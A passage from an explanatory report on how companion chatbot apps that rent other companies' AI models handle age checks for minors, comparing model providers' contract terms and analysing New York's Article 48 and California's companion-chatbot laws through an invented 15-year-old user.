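# Age checks in companion apps built on other companies' AI models: who does them and who can confirm them

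## How a companion app, its model provider and its user are connected

A companion app offers a chatbot designed for friendship, romance or a similar relationship with the user. The chatbot has a name, usually a face, and some memory of earlier conversations. A large language model generates its replies. Training a good model costs more than most small companies can spend, so many of them pay to use another company's. The company that offers the app to the public (the operator) sends its users' messages to a model provider, which runs a model and sells access to it. The operator's software submits requests and receives replies through an interface called an API.

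Some users are under 18, and both the model providers' terms and a growing number of laws set conditions for users that age, so someone has to find out how old the user is. This is harder when the app rents its model, because one company signs the user up, another company's model writes the replies, and the two companies hold different information.

Tolan, a voice companion from the start-up Portola, is one of the larger apps built on another company's model. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at the start of 2026 and had more than 200,000 monthly users, according to OpenAI's *How Tolan builds voice-first AI with GPT‑5.1* (2026). Smaller operators name their suppliers in their privacy policies. Hailee AI's *Privacy Policy* (2026) lists xAI's Grok, CompanionX's *Privacy Policy* (2026) lists Anthropic, and AI BF GF Chat's *privacy policy* lists the OpenAI API.

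Other operators train their own model, or download one, adjust it and host it themselves. Many mix the two approaches. Chai, a popular companion app, told eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, that it switches to a different, specially trained model when it flags a user's prompt as inappropriate (*Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*). An operator that runs everything itself has no outside provider to inform about its users' ages.

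How many minors use companion apps depends heavily on what counts as a companion app. In *Talking to machines*, Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026 and counted only products whose makers market them as companions. By that definition, 8% had ever used a companion app and 4% had used one in the previous four weeks. Two percent had used one whose terms restrict it to adults. These figures may be somewhat low because the researchers recruited the children through their parents, from online panels, and only 43% of the parents whose child had used a companion knew about it.

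Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) gives a far higher figure, 72% of 1,060 US teenagers, but it also counted teenagers who used ChatGPT or Claude as companions. The Australian figure is the better guide for dedicated companion apps. Neither figure separates apps that rent a model from apps that run their own, so the number of minors whose messages reach an outside provider is unknown.

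### One message, from sign-up to reply

Ines is an invented 15-year-old, and Harbor is an invented companion app that rents its model from another company. Ines's phone holds her real birth date because a parent entered it when setting up the account. The app store displays an age rating for Harbor, but nobody has switched on the setting that would block the download.

On Harbor's first screen, Ines enters a false date of birth that makes her 19. Harbor's server opens an account with her email address and that date, and she picks a character called Theo, a 22-year-old musician. That night she types that she can't sleep, she has a chemistry test first period and her mum is still angry with her. The app sends this message to Harbor's server with her account number.

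The server then assembles a much longer text that ends with Ines's message. The text begins with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that describe Theo, the character the model plays, including his age, his job, his way of teasing and the subjects he avoids. Facts saved from earlier chats come next, followed by the last several exchanges.

This step can involve a lot of editing. According to OpenAI, Tolan's software rebuilds the whole package at every turn from a summary of recent messages, a persona card, retrieved memories, guidance on tone and live signals from the app. A nightly job also deletes memories of little value and resolves contradictions between memories. The provider therefore receives only what the operator selects, which can be much less than the full record of the relationship. If Harbor works similarly, it may include Ines's chemistry test in tonight's request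 and leave it out next week.

Harbor's server sends the package to the model provider with an API key, a secret string that identifies Harbor as the customer to bill. Nothing in the package identifies Ines unless Harbor adds it, and the birth date she typed stays in Harbor's database. The model generates Theo's answer, the provider returns it, Harbor may run it through a filter, and the app shows it under Theo's picture.

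At this point the provider has a fairly strong hint that the user is at school, but it hasn't been told her age. Harbor has the same hint, plus a birth date that doesn't fit it. If the system prompt described the user as an adult, as a romance app's could, the provider would have a claim about her age without the evidence behind it.

Real apps depart from this pattern, usually in ways that leave the companies knowing less. Hailee AI tells its users that it has no server. The name and age they give at the start stay on the phone, and only the conversation and any shared images go to xAI, so neither company holds the stated age. The operator of AI BF GF Chat tells users that it attaches no identifying information to the messages it sends to OpenAI. The *Privacy Policy* of one AI girlfriend app describes a chain from the phone to the operator's server and then to OpenAI, but the app doesn't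 require users to register, so its operator has no account in which to keep an age.

### What each company holds, and who has a contract with whom

Other companies can operate between the app's operator and the model. A cloud reseller sells access to other companies' models as part of its own hosting business. A routing service takes requests in one format and forwards them to whichever model the operator has chosen. One AI app's *Privacy Policy* lists Google's Gemini, models hosted by the cloud company Nebius, and the routing service OpenRouter as model providers. When a host such as Nebius runs a model that anyone can download, the company that trained the model may receive none of the traffic, in which case the host is the model provider.

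For Ines's message, the information would typically fall out like this:

| Company | What it holds about Ines | What it receives of the chat | Its contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| App store or operating system | Birth date on the phone account; the fact that she installed Harbor | Nothing | With Ines or her parent; with Harbor |
| Harbor, the operator | Email, false birth date, IP address, payments, hours of use | Everything | With Ines; with the store; with the provider or a reseller |
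| Age-check vendor, if Harbor hires one | Her selfie or identity document; the fact that she wants to use Harbor | Nothing | With Harbor |
| Cloud reseller or routing service | Whatever Harbor adds to the request, often nothing | Requests and replies in transit | With Harbor; often with the provider |
| Model provider | Whatever Harbor adds to the request, often nothing | System prompt, selected history, new message, reply | With Harbor or the reseller |

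Ines accepted Harbor's terms when she signed up, and Harbor accepted the provider's terms, including any conditions about minors, when it opened its API account. Ines and the provider normally have no agreement with each other. In AI BF GF Chat's policy, for example, the operator states that it complies with OpenAI's API terms and asks the user to accept the use of OpenAI's service, but the policy is between the operator and the user.

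ChatGPT, by contrast, is a first-party product, meaning that the model provider offers it directly to the public. OpenAI therefore has an account for the user, a history of use and a screen on which to ask for proof of age. Over the API, a provider that suspects Harbor has a 15-year-old user can question Harbor or cut it off, but it can't question Ines itself except by having the model ask her in Theo's voice. If Harbor bought access through a reseller, the provider may have to send even its first inquiry through that company.

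### Ways of establishing an age

Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age or age range. The weakest kind is self-declaration, in which the user states an age or a birth date and nobody checks it. Ines did this on Harbor's first screen.

Age verification takes the user's age from a reliable record. Harbor could ask for a passport or driving licence, or have a vendor look the user up in official or commercial records. Age estimation uses a physical feature, nearly always the face. The user takes a selfie, and software judges how old the person in it looks. People confuse the two methods because both can involve a selfie. The method is verification if the software compares the selfie with the photo on an identity document, because the age comes from the document, and estimation if the software judges age from the face alone.

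Age prediction infers age from behaviour, account data or the text of conversations. The chemistry test, the hour at which Ines writes and her spelling could all feed into it. The user doesn't have to do anything. In *Age Assurance Online*, a technical review from Georgetown University's Knight-Georgetown Institute, Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper (2026) judge behavioural evidence poorly suited to being the main check because it can't establish a user's age on first contact. Harbor would have to let Ines chat for a while before it could predict her age.

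An operator attestation is the operator's assurance to the model provider that it keeps minors out or protects them. It covers the operator's practices as a whole and need not mention any particular user. An age signal is a message from one company's system to another's that gives one user's age range, such as "under 18". (Rescorla and colleagues use "age signal" more broadly, for the evidence itself, such as a selfie or an identity document.) A signal can be no more reliable than the method that produced it. If Harbor had passed on the age Ines declared, the provider would have received a correctly formatted signal that listed her as an adult.

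Rescorla and colleagues explain that when a service uses an outside vendor to check ages, the vendor usually learns who the user is and which service they want, while the service learns only whether the user falls in the permitted age range. No technical barrier stops the vendor and the service from matching their records. This is a bigger worry with an app built for romance than with most others, because the fact that someone uses it is private.

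### Two ways to be wrong

Any of these methods can mistake a minor for an adult, as happened with Ines, or an adult for a minor. Making a check stricter reduces the first kind of error but increases the second.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people sign up to Harbor and 1,000 of them are minors. A check that wrongly passes 5% of minors and wrongly stops 10% of adults lets through 50 minors and stops 900 adults. Nearly half of the 1,850 people it treats as minors are adults. Harbor could tighten the check so that only 1% of minors, or 10, get through. But if the stricter setting also stops 30% of adults, 2,700 of them have to prove their age some other way or leave. Real services that depend on facial age estimation face this trade-off because it can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, so they have to turn away everyone who doesn't look clearly older than the limit.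 Rescorla and colleagues conclude that no feasible system could keep out every minor without also blocking large numbers of adults.

They also separate random errors from systematic ones, which operators need to handle differently. If the software estimates a 17-year-old's age as 17 on one try and 18 on the next, the user can keep trying until they pass, unless the operator limits the attempts. If it estimates an adult's age as 17 every time, retrying won't help, and the adult needs a different method. This is one reason the review recommends that a service offer several methods.

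The harm from each error depends on what the operator does with the result of the age check. If Harbor shuts minors out entirely, an adult it mistakes for a minor loses access to a character they may have talked to for months. If it instead gives minors a milder version, with no romance and fewer late-night notifications, the same adult gets that version of the character until they show they are an adult. Minors also have less reason to get around the check if the version for their age is still worth using, though this probably helps less in an app whose main attraction is romance.

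### Assessing, communicating and protecting

An age check has an effect only if someone acts on the result. *Assigning Responsibility for Age Assurance* (Winecoff and Cooper, 2026), a policy brief published by the Knight-Georgetown Institute in July, divides age assurance into three functions: assessing the user's age, communicating the result to the service that needs it, and applying the protections or restrictions that fit that age. One company can perform all three functions, or several companies can share them.

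Harbor handled the whole age check itself. It asked Ines her age, passed the answer from its sign-up screen to its own server, and gave her the adult version. It could instead have hired a vendor to judge her age from a selfie and report whether she was over 18. Or the phone's operating system could have established her age range when her parent set up the account, then passed it to Harbor. Harbor would then have received an age range that contradicted her false birth date on the first evening. It would still have had to decide which to believe and then change what Theo was allowed to do.

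Winecoff and Cooper name device makers, operating systems, app stores, age-check vendors and app developers as companies that might carry out these functions. They do not list companies that supply the models behind other companies' apps, though such a company could take on any of the three. It could run age prediction on the conversations it receives, accept an age signal from Harbor with each request, or apply protections in the model itself, such as having it decline to play a romantic partner when the user is a minor, regardless of Harbor's system prompt.

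Harbor and the provider each control some of the protections. Harbor decides on Theo's character, what he remembers and how often the app sends notifications, while the provider decides which instructions its model will refuse to follow. The provider can impose some limits on every user of every app without knowing their ages. To apply a limit only to minors, it must either assess the user's age itself or receive the result from a company that has. The request carrying Ines's message about her chemistry test contained no such result.

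## What model providers' terms require of operators

The provider whose model answered Ines has an agreement with Harbor but not with her. Model providers therefore put their rules about users into their contracts with operators. A contract term that makes the operator responsible for such a rule is called a flow-down term.

SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for business customers, last updated on October 27, require the operator, for example, to follow SpaceXSI's rules and not to let its users break them. (SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence, is the current name of xAI, which makes Grok.) The operator must also keep enforceable terms with its users that protect SpaceXSI at least as well as the operator's own contract with SpaceXSI does. SpaceXSI states that it has no contract with the users and holds the operator liable for everything they do. If a user breaks a rule, the operator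 must cut that user off when SpaceXSI reasonably asks. If someone sues SpaceXSI over the operator's app, the operator must defend the case and cover the losses.

A rule against minors would reach users the same way. The provider writes it into Harbor's contract, Harbor copies it into its own terms of service, and Ines accepts those with a tap. When she then chats with Theo, she breaks Harbor's terms, and Harbor may be breaking the provider's. Harbor has a reason to be careful because the provider can act against it, but at this point neither company has found out that Ines is 15.

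How careful Harbor has to be depends on the model provider's terms. Providers differ on whether minors may use the app, whether the operator must check ages, which method it must use, and what it must show the provider.

### Whether minors may use the app

Google has the strictest rule. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), effective March 23, prohibits operators from using the Gemini API in any service that is "directed towards or is likely to be accessed by" people under 18. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2025) had the same wording the previous May. Operators control the design and marketing that mostly determine whether an app is directed towards minors, but they can still break the rule if minors they never sought are likely to use the app. Google doesn't specify how likely that use must be, and the clause has no exception for parental consent.

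Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) announced on May 10 that, from June 6, operators could use its API in products for minors if they agreed to adopt certain safety features and told users that the product relied on AI. It gave test preparation and tutoring as examples of how younger users could benefit. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* confirms that the company still restricts its own consumer products to adults. A minor therefore may not open a Claude account but may talk to Claude through another company's app.

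Anthropic argues in its guidelines for organisations serving minors that operators are best placed to understand how their own users interact with the product. That is plausible for a tutoring company that enrols pupils through their schools, but much less so for a companion app whose only evidence of age is a birth date someone typed in. Anthropic's permission isn't limited to education, though, so a companion app can rely on it too.

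As of June 2025, OpenAI's services agreement barred operators from letting minors use its services without consent from a parent or guardian. OpenAI's *Business terms* contain the same rule and also forbid sending the company personal information about children under 13, or under the local age of digital consent. The commercial terms of the French company Mistral AI had nearly identical wording on May 11, 2026, according to *Children's Data Restriction*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Mistral has since changed those terms, and one revision took effect on August 5, according to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms*.

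A parental consent rule implies an age check, because an operator can't know whose parents to ask until it knows which users are minors. Neither OpenAI nor Mistral states this in its clause. ConductAtlas, commenting on Mistral's clause, concludes that businesses with child users must implement age verification as well as parental consent, though Mistral itself mentions only consent.

SpaceXSI has no rule about the age of an operator's users. It describes its business terms as being for API users who are at least 18, but these are the businesses that buy access, and it defines the operator's end users separately. SpaceXSI's consumer *Terms of Service* (2026), also updated on October 27, requires users of its own chatbot, Grok, to be at least 13, and those aged 13 to 17 need a parent's permission. If a user signs in with an account on the social network X, SpaceXSI may receive the date of birth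 stored there.

Both Anthropic and SpaceXSI have stricter age requirements for people who use their products directly than for people who use them through an operator. An operator could offer Grok to a 12-year-old without breaking any age rule in SpaceXSI's contract, provided that doing so was legal. Mistral AI treats the two groups more alike. It requires users of its own products to be at least 13, and minors to have a parent's permission.

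### Whether the operator must check ages, and how

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says products serving minors "must comply" with its separate guidelines for such products, but those guidelines say only that organisations "should" adopt additional safety features, which "may include" age verification, content filters, monitoring and educational resources. Anthropic's guidance for developers says it "requires" the same safeguards, then calls them a range of possible measures. The current version of the *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

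The most natural reading is that an operator serving minors must have some safeguards suited to its product but may choose which ones, and may decide not to check ages. The operator has firmer duties to tell users that they are talking to an AI system and to comply with child-safety and privacy laws. Anthropic may also supply a child-safety system prompt, which it says such operators "should" use.

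OpenAI uses "must" more freely, but to require a result. Under its *Under 18 API Guidance*, as it stood in June 2026, organisations serving minors must take reasonable steps to make sure that content is safe and appropriate for their age. The last step listed as one this may include is age assurance "where required or otherwise appropriate for your use case". "Required" presumably refers mainly to the law. "Appropriate" leaves the decision to the operator, though OpenAI may disagree with it. The operator is solely responsible for its own and its users' compliance with the law, a point OpenAI repeats for users in *Build with child safety in mind*.

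Anthropic mentions age verification, while OpenAI uses the term "age assurance," which is broad enough to include self-declaration. OpenAI doesn't set a minimum standard, so an operator could argue that a birth-date field is enough. That argument would be weak for a romance app, but the guidance doesn't rule it out.

OpenAI's documents also conflict on the personal data of children under 13. In the guidance, OpenAI tells operators not to process this data unless they first turn on zero data retention, a setting meant to stop OpenAI from storing the content of requests and replies. The business terms forbid sending such data at all. An operator bound by both would be wise to follow the stricter rule.

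Google requires that minors be unlikely to use the app, but it doesn't mention age checks and leaves the operator to work out how to meet the requirement. In 2025 a developer, masachika, asked on Google Cloud's community forum whether a date of birth given at registration would be enough (*Question Regarding Age Restrictions for the Gemini API*). Another member replied that it was generally acceptable if the operator stated the age limit clearly in its terms and enforced "appropriate checks", and suggested something stronger for riskier uses. Nothing in the thread shows that this member worked for Google, so an operator couldn't safely treat the answer as Google's own.

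None of the five providers, including Mistral and SpaceXSI, tells operators what kind of age check would satisfy it or what error rate it would accept.

### What the operator must show the provider

None of these terms requires an operator to prove that it has an age check before it starts sending messages. According to the change log in its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI required developers to register their applications until November 2022, then replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring. The current version, effective November 20, 2026, now requires companies that give others direct access to OpenAI's models to get OpenAI's review and approval first. A routing service would therefore need approval, but an app that merely runs on one of those models, such as Harbor, wouldn't.

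Anthropic says it will periodically audit organisations for compliance with its guidelines for products serving minors. If an operator has a high rate of violations and hasn't adopted the safeguards, Anthropic may ask it to adopt them, and may suspend or close the account if the operator refuses or the violations continue. Because this procedure starts with a high rate of violations, an operator that never checks ages but rarely triggers a violation is unlikely to face it. Ines's message about her chemistry test broke no content rule, so it probably wouldn't count towards Harbor's rate. Anthropic also says, again using the word "should", that operators should state publicly that they comply with child-safety laws.

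OpenAI also reserves a right to audit. Customers who "fail to demonstrate compliance" may receive a warning, and they may lose access after repeated or serious failures. That wording puts the burden of proof on the operator, which is stricter than Anthropic's approach. OpenAI doesn't describe what would count as adequate proof.

Under SpaceXSI's terms, neither company has to produce evidence until one of them suspects a breach. Each must then notify the other and cooperate, including by sharing relevant logs and records on reasonable request. Those records may contain little evidence of users' ages. Hailee AI, which runs on Grok, doesn't hold its users' stated ages. SpaceXSI may have even less, because its customers promise not to knowingly send it personal data except through its zero-retention service, which deletes each conversation within an hour. Companion chats almost certainly contain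 personal data, so if the operator keeps that promise, SpaceXSI won't have old conversations to examine.

Google doesn't ask operators for any information about age. It may review apps that loosen its safety settings, and it logs paid traffic for a limited period to detect violations of its Prohibited Use Policy. The rule about under-18s is in the API terms rather than in that policy, so it isn't clear that Google could search those logs for signs of teenage users.

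### When another company sells the access

An operator that buys access through an intermediary usually has to follow the original provider's rules too. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells access to Claude and other models through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* requires customers and their users to follow Anthropic's Usage Policy when they use Claude. Anthropic also applies the policy to anyone who reaches Claude through a cloud provider or authorised reseller. Harbor would therefore have the same duties towards minors whether it bought access from Anthropic or from AWS.

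Mistral's rules depend more on how an operator gets and runs the model. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025), effective November 28 of that year, doesn't apply to its open-source models or to models that run on a partner's or customer's infrastructure. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), effective May 28, cover the latter instead, and also forbid operators to let minors use its products without a parent's consent. But Mistral states in the same document that it has no access to the infrastructure or the customer's data. It may audit only customers who buy through a reseller and run the model on their own machines, at most once a year and with 30 business days' notice. The audit covers the licence and the deletion of the model when the contract ends. Because the licence is conditional on following the rest of the terms, an auditor could perhaps also check compliance with the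 rule on minors, but that is clearly not the audit's purpose.

The *Terms of Service Enterprise* of OpenRouter, a routing service, require customers to read and accept the terms of each model they use, and make the customer solely responsible for any violation. If OpenRouter or the model's provider detects a violation, the customer can lose access to that model without notice. A companion app that switches between models could therefore follow the rules on one message and break them on the next because the second message went to Gemini.

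OpenRouter also raised its own minimum age from 13 to 18 on August 31, 2026, and dropped the option of parental consent, according to an automated summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenRouter Terms of Service* (2026). The change probably matters little for companion apps' users, because they don't normally have OpenRouter accounts. The relevant rule for them is the one attached to the model.

The table sets out the answers for each company.

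| Company | May minors use the app? | Must the operator check ages? | By what method? | What must the operator show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, March 2026 | No, and they must not be likely to | Not stated | None named | Nothing about age |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Yes, with added safeguards | Optional; one of several suggested measures | "Age verification", with no standard set | Nothing in advance; periodic audits |
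| OpenAI, guidance of June 2026 | Yes, with a parent's consent under its contracts | Where required or appropriate | "Age assurance", with no standard set | Nothing in advance; compliance, if audited |
| SpaceXSI, October 2026 | No age rule; the law applies | No | None named | Relevant records after a suspected breach |
| Mistral AI through partners, May 2026 | Yes, with a parent's consent | Not stated, though consent depends on it | None named | Nothing about age; a narrow audit in some cases |
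| AWS, for Claude | As for Anthropic | As for Anthropic | As for Anthropic | As for Anthropic |
| OpenRouter | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

### Romantic and sexual role-play

Companion apps must also follow content rules, which affect how much depends on the age check. Anthropic bans sexually explicit content for everyone, including "erotic chats". An operator that complies can't offer Ines an explicit conversation with Theo, whether it believes she is 15 or 19. Anthropic separately bans role-play that sexualises minors, and counts anyone under 18 as a minor, whatever the local law.

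OpenAI's usage policies do not ban sexual content in general, but they forbid exposing minors to it, along with "underaged sexual or violent roleplay". That phrase could refer to the age of the user or of the character. It appears in a list about teenagers' use of OpenAI's products, which suggests the user. Either way, another part of the page bans role-play that sexualises a child character. In an app that offers sexual role-play to adults, the same reply from the model can therefore be acceptable or forbidden depending on the user's age, which the operator must know to tell the two cases apart.

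The rules on romance without sex are less clear. OpenAI's usage policies don't mention it, but OpenAI does cover it in a set of ready-made rules that developers can use to filter content for teenagers. It released the set in March 2026 with *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). One category is romantic or violent role-play, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI intends the set as a starting point. Developers don't have to use it. OpenAI evidently regards romantic role-play with teenagers as a risk, but an operator that let Theo flirt with a 15-year-old wouldn't obviously break a binding rule, as long as the conversation wasn't sexual.

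The remaining providers have few relevant rules. SpaceXSI's acceptable use policy (2026), in force since August 14, forbids "sexualizing or exploiting children" but has no general ban on sexual role-play and no rule about users who are minors taking part in it. Mistral AI bans child sexual abuse material but has no specific rule on role-play.

### Three versions of Harbor

The practical effect of this wording depends on the kind of app. Suppose first that Harbor is for adults only, with an 18+ label and a checkbox at sign-up, which Ines ticks.

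Google's rule could still apply to this version. Harbor isn't directed towards minors, but whether they are likely to use it is a question of fact, and a checkbox does very little to make that less likely. The Australian survey by Herbert and colleagues found that a few children use adults-only companion apps, but it doesn't show how many use any particular one. Harbor's own messages would be better evidence. If they often mention homework and being grounded, the operator would struggle to argue that minors are unlikely to use the app.

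An adults-only label may reduce what Anthropic and OpenAI require of an operator. Both address their guidance to organisations that serve minors, and Harbor would say it doesn't serve them. If that argument holds, the only passages in which either company mentions age checks don't apply to an app that badly needs one. The argument might fail with Anthropic, whose guidelines cover organisations "providing minors with the ability to directly interact" with a product built on its API, because a checkbox arguably provides that ability. OpenAI's and Mistral's consent clauses apply whatever the label, but they forbid the operator to *allow* minors to use the service without consent. Harbor could say that Ines lied, so it never allowed her in. That defence is reasonable on her first evening but weak after she has sent months of messages about school.

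Now suppose that Harbor openly accepts users from 13 and leaves out romance. It can't use Gemini, however good Harbor's safeguards are. It can use Claude if it adopts suitable safeguards and tells users, at the start of each session or in the app's interface, that Theo is an AI. With an OpenAI model, it must also make the content suitable for teenagers and get a parent's consent. OpenAI doesn't explain how to get that consent, and letting Ines tick a box to confirm that her mother agrees would have the same weakness as the first version. The Mistral clause, as copied by ConductAtlas, requires "legally adequate" consent, which implies that some kinds of consent aren't enough. With Grok, Harbor's only duties specific to teenage users would be those imposed by law.

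These terms create a bad incentive. An operator that admits to having teenage users takes on more written duties than one that puts up an age checkbox and checks no further, even though the second operator may have just as many teenage users and may be giving them the adult version.

In the third version, Harbor is a general companion for chatting and practising languages. It has no adult content and doesn't advertise to teenagers, but many of them use it. Google's "likely to be accessed" wording fits this case almost exactly, so the operator would need another model or an effective way to keep teenagers out. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably both regard the app as serving minors, because minors use it. Neither company says how many minors must use an app for it to count, or how much an operator must do to find out whether it has any. OpenAI's phrase "appropriate for your use case" could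 support a fairly light check here, because an adult and a teenager would get much the same conversation. The consent clause is harder to satisfy, because Harbor would need a parent's agreement for each teenage user and has no way yet of telling which users are teenagers.

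## Which company the law makes responsible

The model providers' contracts mostly let the operator decide whether to check ages, but US state laws are taking that decision away. These laws apply to the company that offers the chatbot to the public, which in Ines's case is Harbor. A company that only supplies the model faces more legal risk from lawsuits by injured families than from these laws.

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted a dozen states with companion chatbot laws by September 1, 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. New York and California have each enacted a second, stricter law since then.

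### New York binds whoever provides the chatbot

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's new law, Article 48 of the state's General Business Law, on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final print of the bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), defines an operator as any person or business "who provides a covered AI companion to a user". A covered AI companion is a generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". Harbor fits this definition even though another company trained the model. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, warns that a brand with a licensed model behind its own chat window shouldn't assume the law applies only to its supplier.

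The statute uses the word "operator", but press coverage has been less precise. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News, names the "chatbot developer" as the party facing the lawsuit, which a reader could take to mean the company that built the model.

Article 48 lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". Some, such as promoting suicide or producing sexually explicit material, would be unsafe in any product. Others are normal in companion apps. The chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has feelings, imply a personal relationship with the user, flatter the user, or present opinions as its own. It also may not use personal matters the user mentioned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Theo does nearly all of these things. If Ines told him about her chemistry test at midnight, he couldn't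 ask the next afternoon how it went.

An operator may offer these features to a user in New York only if the user isn't a "covered minor" and the operator has used a permitted method to establish that. The attorney general can write rules on methods. Until those rules take effect, the operator may rely on self-declaration only when the user declares that they are under 18. Harbor could therefore have relied on Ines's real birth date to treat her as a minor, but it can't rely on the false one to give her Theo.

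Harbor must also offer more than one method, including at least one that either doesn't rely on government identification or lets the user stay anonymous to Harbor. It may use the information it collects only to determine age, and must delete it immediately afterwards unless another law requires otherwise.

An 18+ label and a checkbox may exempt an operator from some duties under its provider's contract, but they don't satisfy the New York law. Without a proper age check, Harbor breaks that law by offering these features to anyone in the state, even a 40-year-old.

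The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages, profits and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. An operator that rents its model may have no such algorithm. Users can't sue under Article 48. The article began as a bill that would have let injured users seek punitive damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026).

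Early reports gave different starting dates for the law. Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law* put it six months away, while *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) gave January 1, which matches the bill's final print. A New York governor can't edit an ordinary bill before signing it, so the text Hochul signed as chapter 368 should match that print. The state's online *General Business Law* already lists Article 48.

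The law's text could still change. Bot Mutiny noticed that the Senate's page for the bill lists an approval memo, where New York governors sometimes record changes they have agreed on with the legislature. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) notes that Hochul can use chapter amendments, follow-up bills that alter a law she has signed. An operator preparing for January should check for such an amendment.

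### What it takes to know that a user is a minor

Many laws that protect children online apply only once a company knows that a user is a minor, a standard called actual knowledge. This standard benefits companies that don't ask users their age. Harbor's database lists Ines as 19, so under a pure actual-knowledge law, Harbor would not yet have to protect her as a minor.

Article 48 uses the same standard in its definition of a covered minor, which is a user whom the operator actually knows to be a minor. But it also requires the operator to check every user's age before offering the restricted features. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), a memo from a New York business group about an earlier print, objected that these two standards conflict, but the final print kept both.

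The duty to check ages and the actual-knowledge standard can work together, though the drafting is clumsy. Suppose Harbor never checks Ines's age. It doesn't know that she is a minor, so she isn't a covered minor, but Harbor still breaks the law by skipping the required check. Now suppose Harbor runs a permitted check that wrongly identifies her as an adult. Harbor has done what the law requires and still doesn't know her age, so it probably isn't liable. On this reading, the duty to check covers everyone, and the actual-knowledge standard protects an operator whose reasonable check gave the wrong result.

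That protection could end if Ines later tells Theo that she is 15. Harbor's server would store the message, but perhaps no employee would ever read it. Article 48 doesn't define actual knowledge, so a court would have to decide whether a stored message is enough to establish it. Because the law lets operators believe users who say they are minors, a plain statement of age ought to count. A remark about a chemistry test is weaker evidence, since adults take chemistry tests too.

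The model provider would have received the same sentence, but the legal test is whether "the operator" knows, and the provider's knowledge doesn't automatically count as Harbor's. If the provider wrote to Harbor that one of Harbor's users had said she was 15, Harbor could hardly claim not to know. An operator in a state with a knowledge-only law therefore has a reason to prefer a provider that doesn't tell it when users say they are minors.

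### Could the model provider be an operator too?

A lawyer for New York could try to argue that the model provider is an operator because it provides the companion to Ines through Harbor. Article 48 defines generative AI as a class of AI models, and the provider's model generates every word that Ines reads. The definition of an operator also doesn't require an account or a contract with the user.

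On balance, the text suggests that Harbor is an operator and the model provider is not. It defines an AI model as "a component of an information system", while a covered AI companion is a system with an interface that people can talk to. The provider sells the component and Harbor offers the system. The law also uses the words "directly or indirectly" to describe the profits that the attorney general can recover, but not to define an operator. The age-check duties also make little sense for a provider, which has no screen on which to offer Ines a choice of methods.

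The definition of a covered user also helps the provider because it excludes anyone acting as an operator, so selling API access to Harbor doesn't count as providing a companion to a covered user. To hold the provider responsible, a court would have to treat Ines herself as the provider's user. No court has interpreted the definition yet.

The same company can still be an operator in its other business. OpenAI, for example, owes the duties itself when it provides ChatGPT directly to a New Yorker. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) explains that the definition of an operator also includes the members, affiliates, subsidiaries and beneficial owners of a business that provide a covered companion. Courts must also hold affiliated companies jointly liable if the companies purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and that structure would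 block recovery. These provisions wouldn't affect a provider whose only tie to Harbor is an API contract, but a provider that owned Harbor would have to consider them.

Article 48 also defines a "responsible party", which includes any individual who effectively controls an operator's compliance. The term never appears again in the print, so the definition currently adds no one to the list of people the attorney general can sue. Even if the term were used elsewhere, this wording might cover executives but not a supplier company that dictates how its customers behave, because an "individual" in this law is a human being.

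### Contract terms that New York makes void

Flow-down terms often come with a promise by the operator to cover the provider's losses, as in SpaceXSI's contract. Article 48 restricts some of these promises by voiding terms that would waive or obstruct liability for a violation, or shift the liability to someone in exchange for access to "an operator's products or services".

Sheppard's *New York Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That Interact With Kids* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the clause as covering terms that try to shift liability to users. So Harbor's terms of service couldn't require Ines or her mother to pay a fine that resulted from Ines lying about her age.

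The contract between Harbor and its provider is harder to assess. If Harbor is the only operator, any fine under Article 48 falls on Harbor, and the provider has no fine to shift. If a court treated the provider as an operator, the API would arguably be an operator's service, and a term making Harbor pay the provider's fine in exchange for access could be void. Harbor's promise to pay might therefore fail in the one situation where the provider needed it for this law, though it would still be useful against other kinds of claim. The clause doesn't affect terms that only require Harbor to keep minors out or get a parent's consent, because those don't move liability from one company to another.

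### California and the states that rely on knowledge

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, applies to any entity that offers a companion chatbot to Californians, wherever the entity is based, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. It gave operators extra duties towards users they knew were minors, such as telling them that they are talking to an AI.

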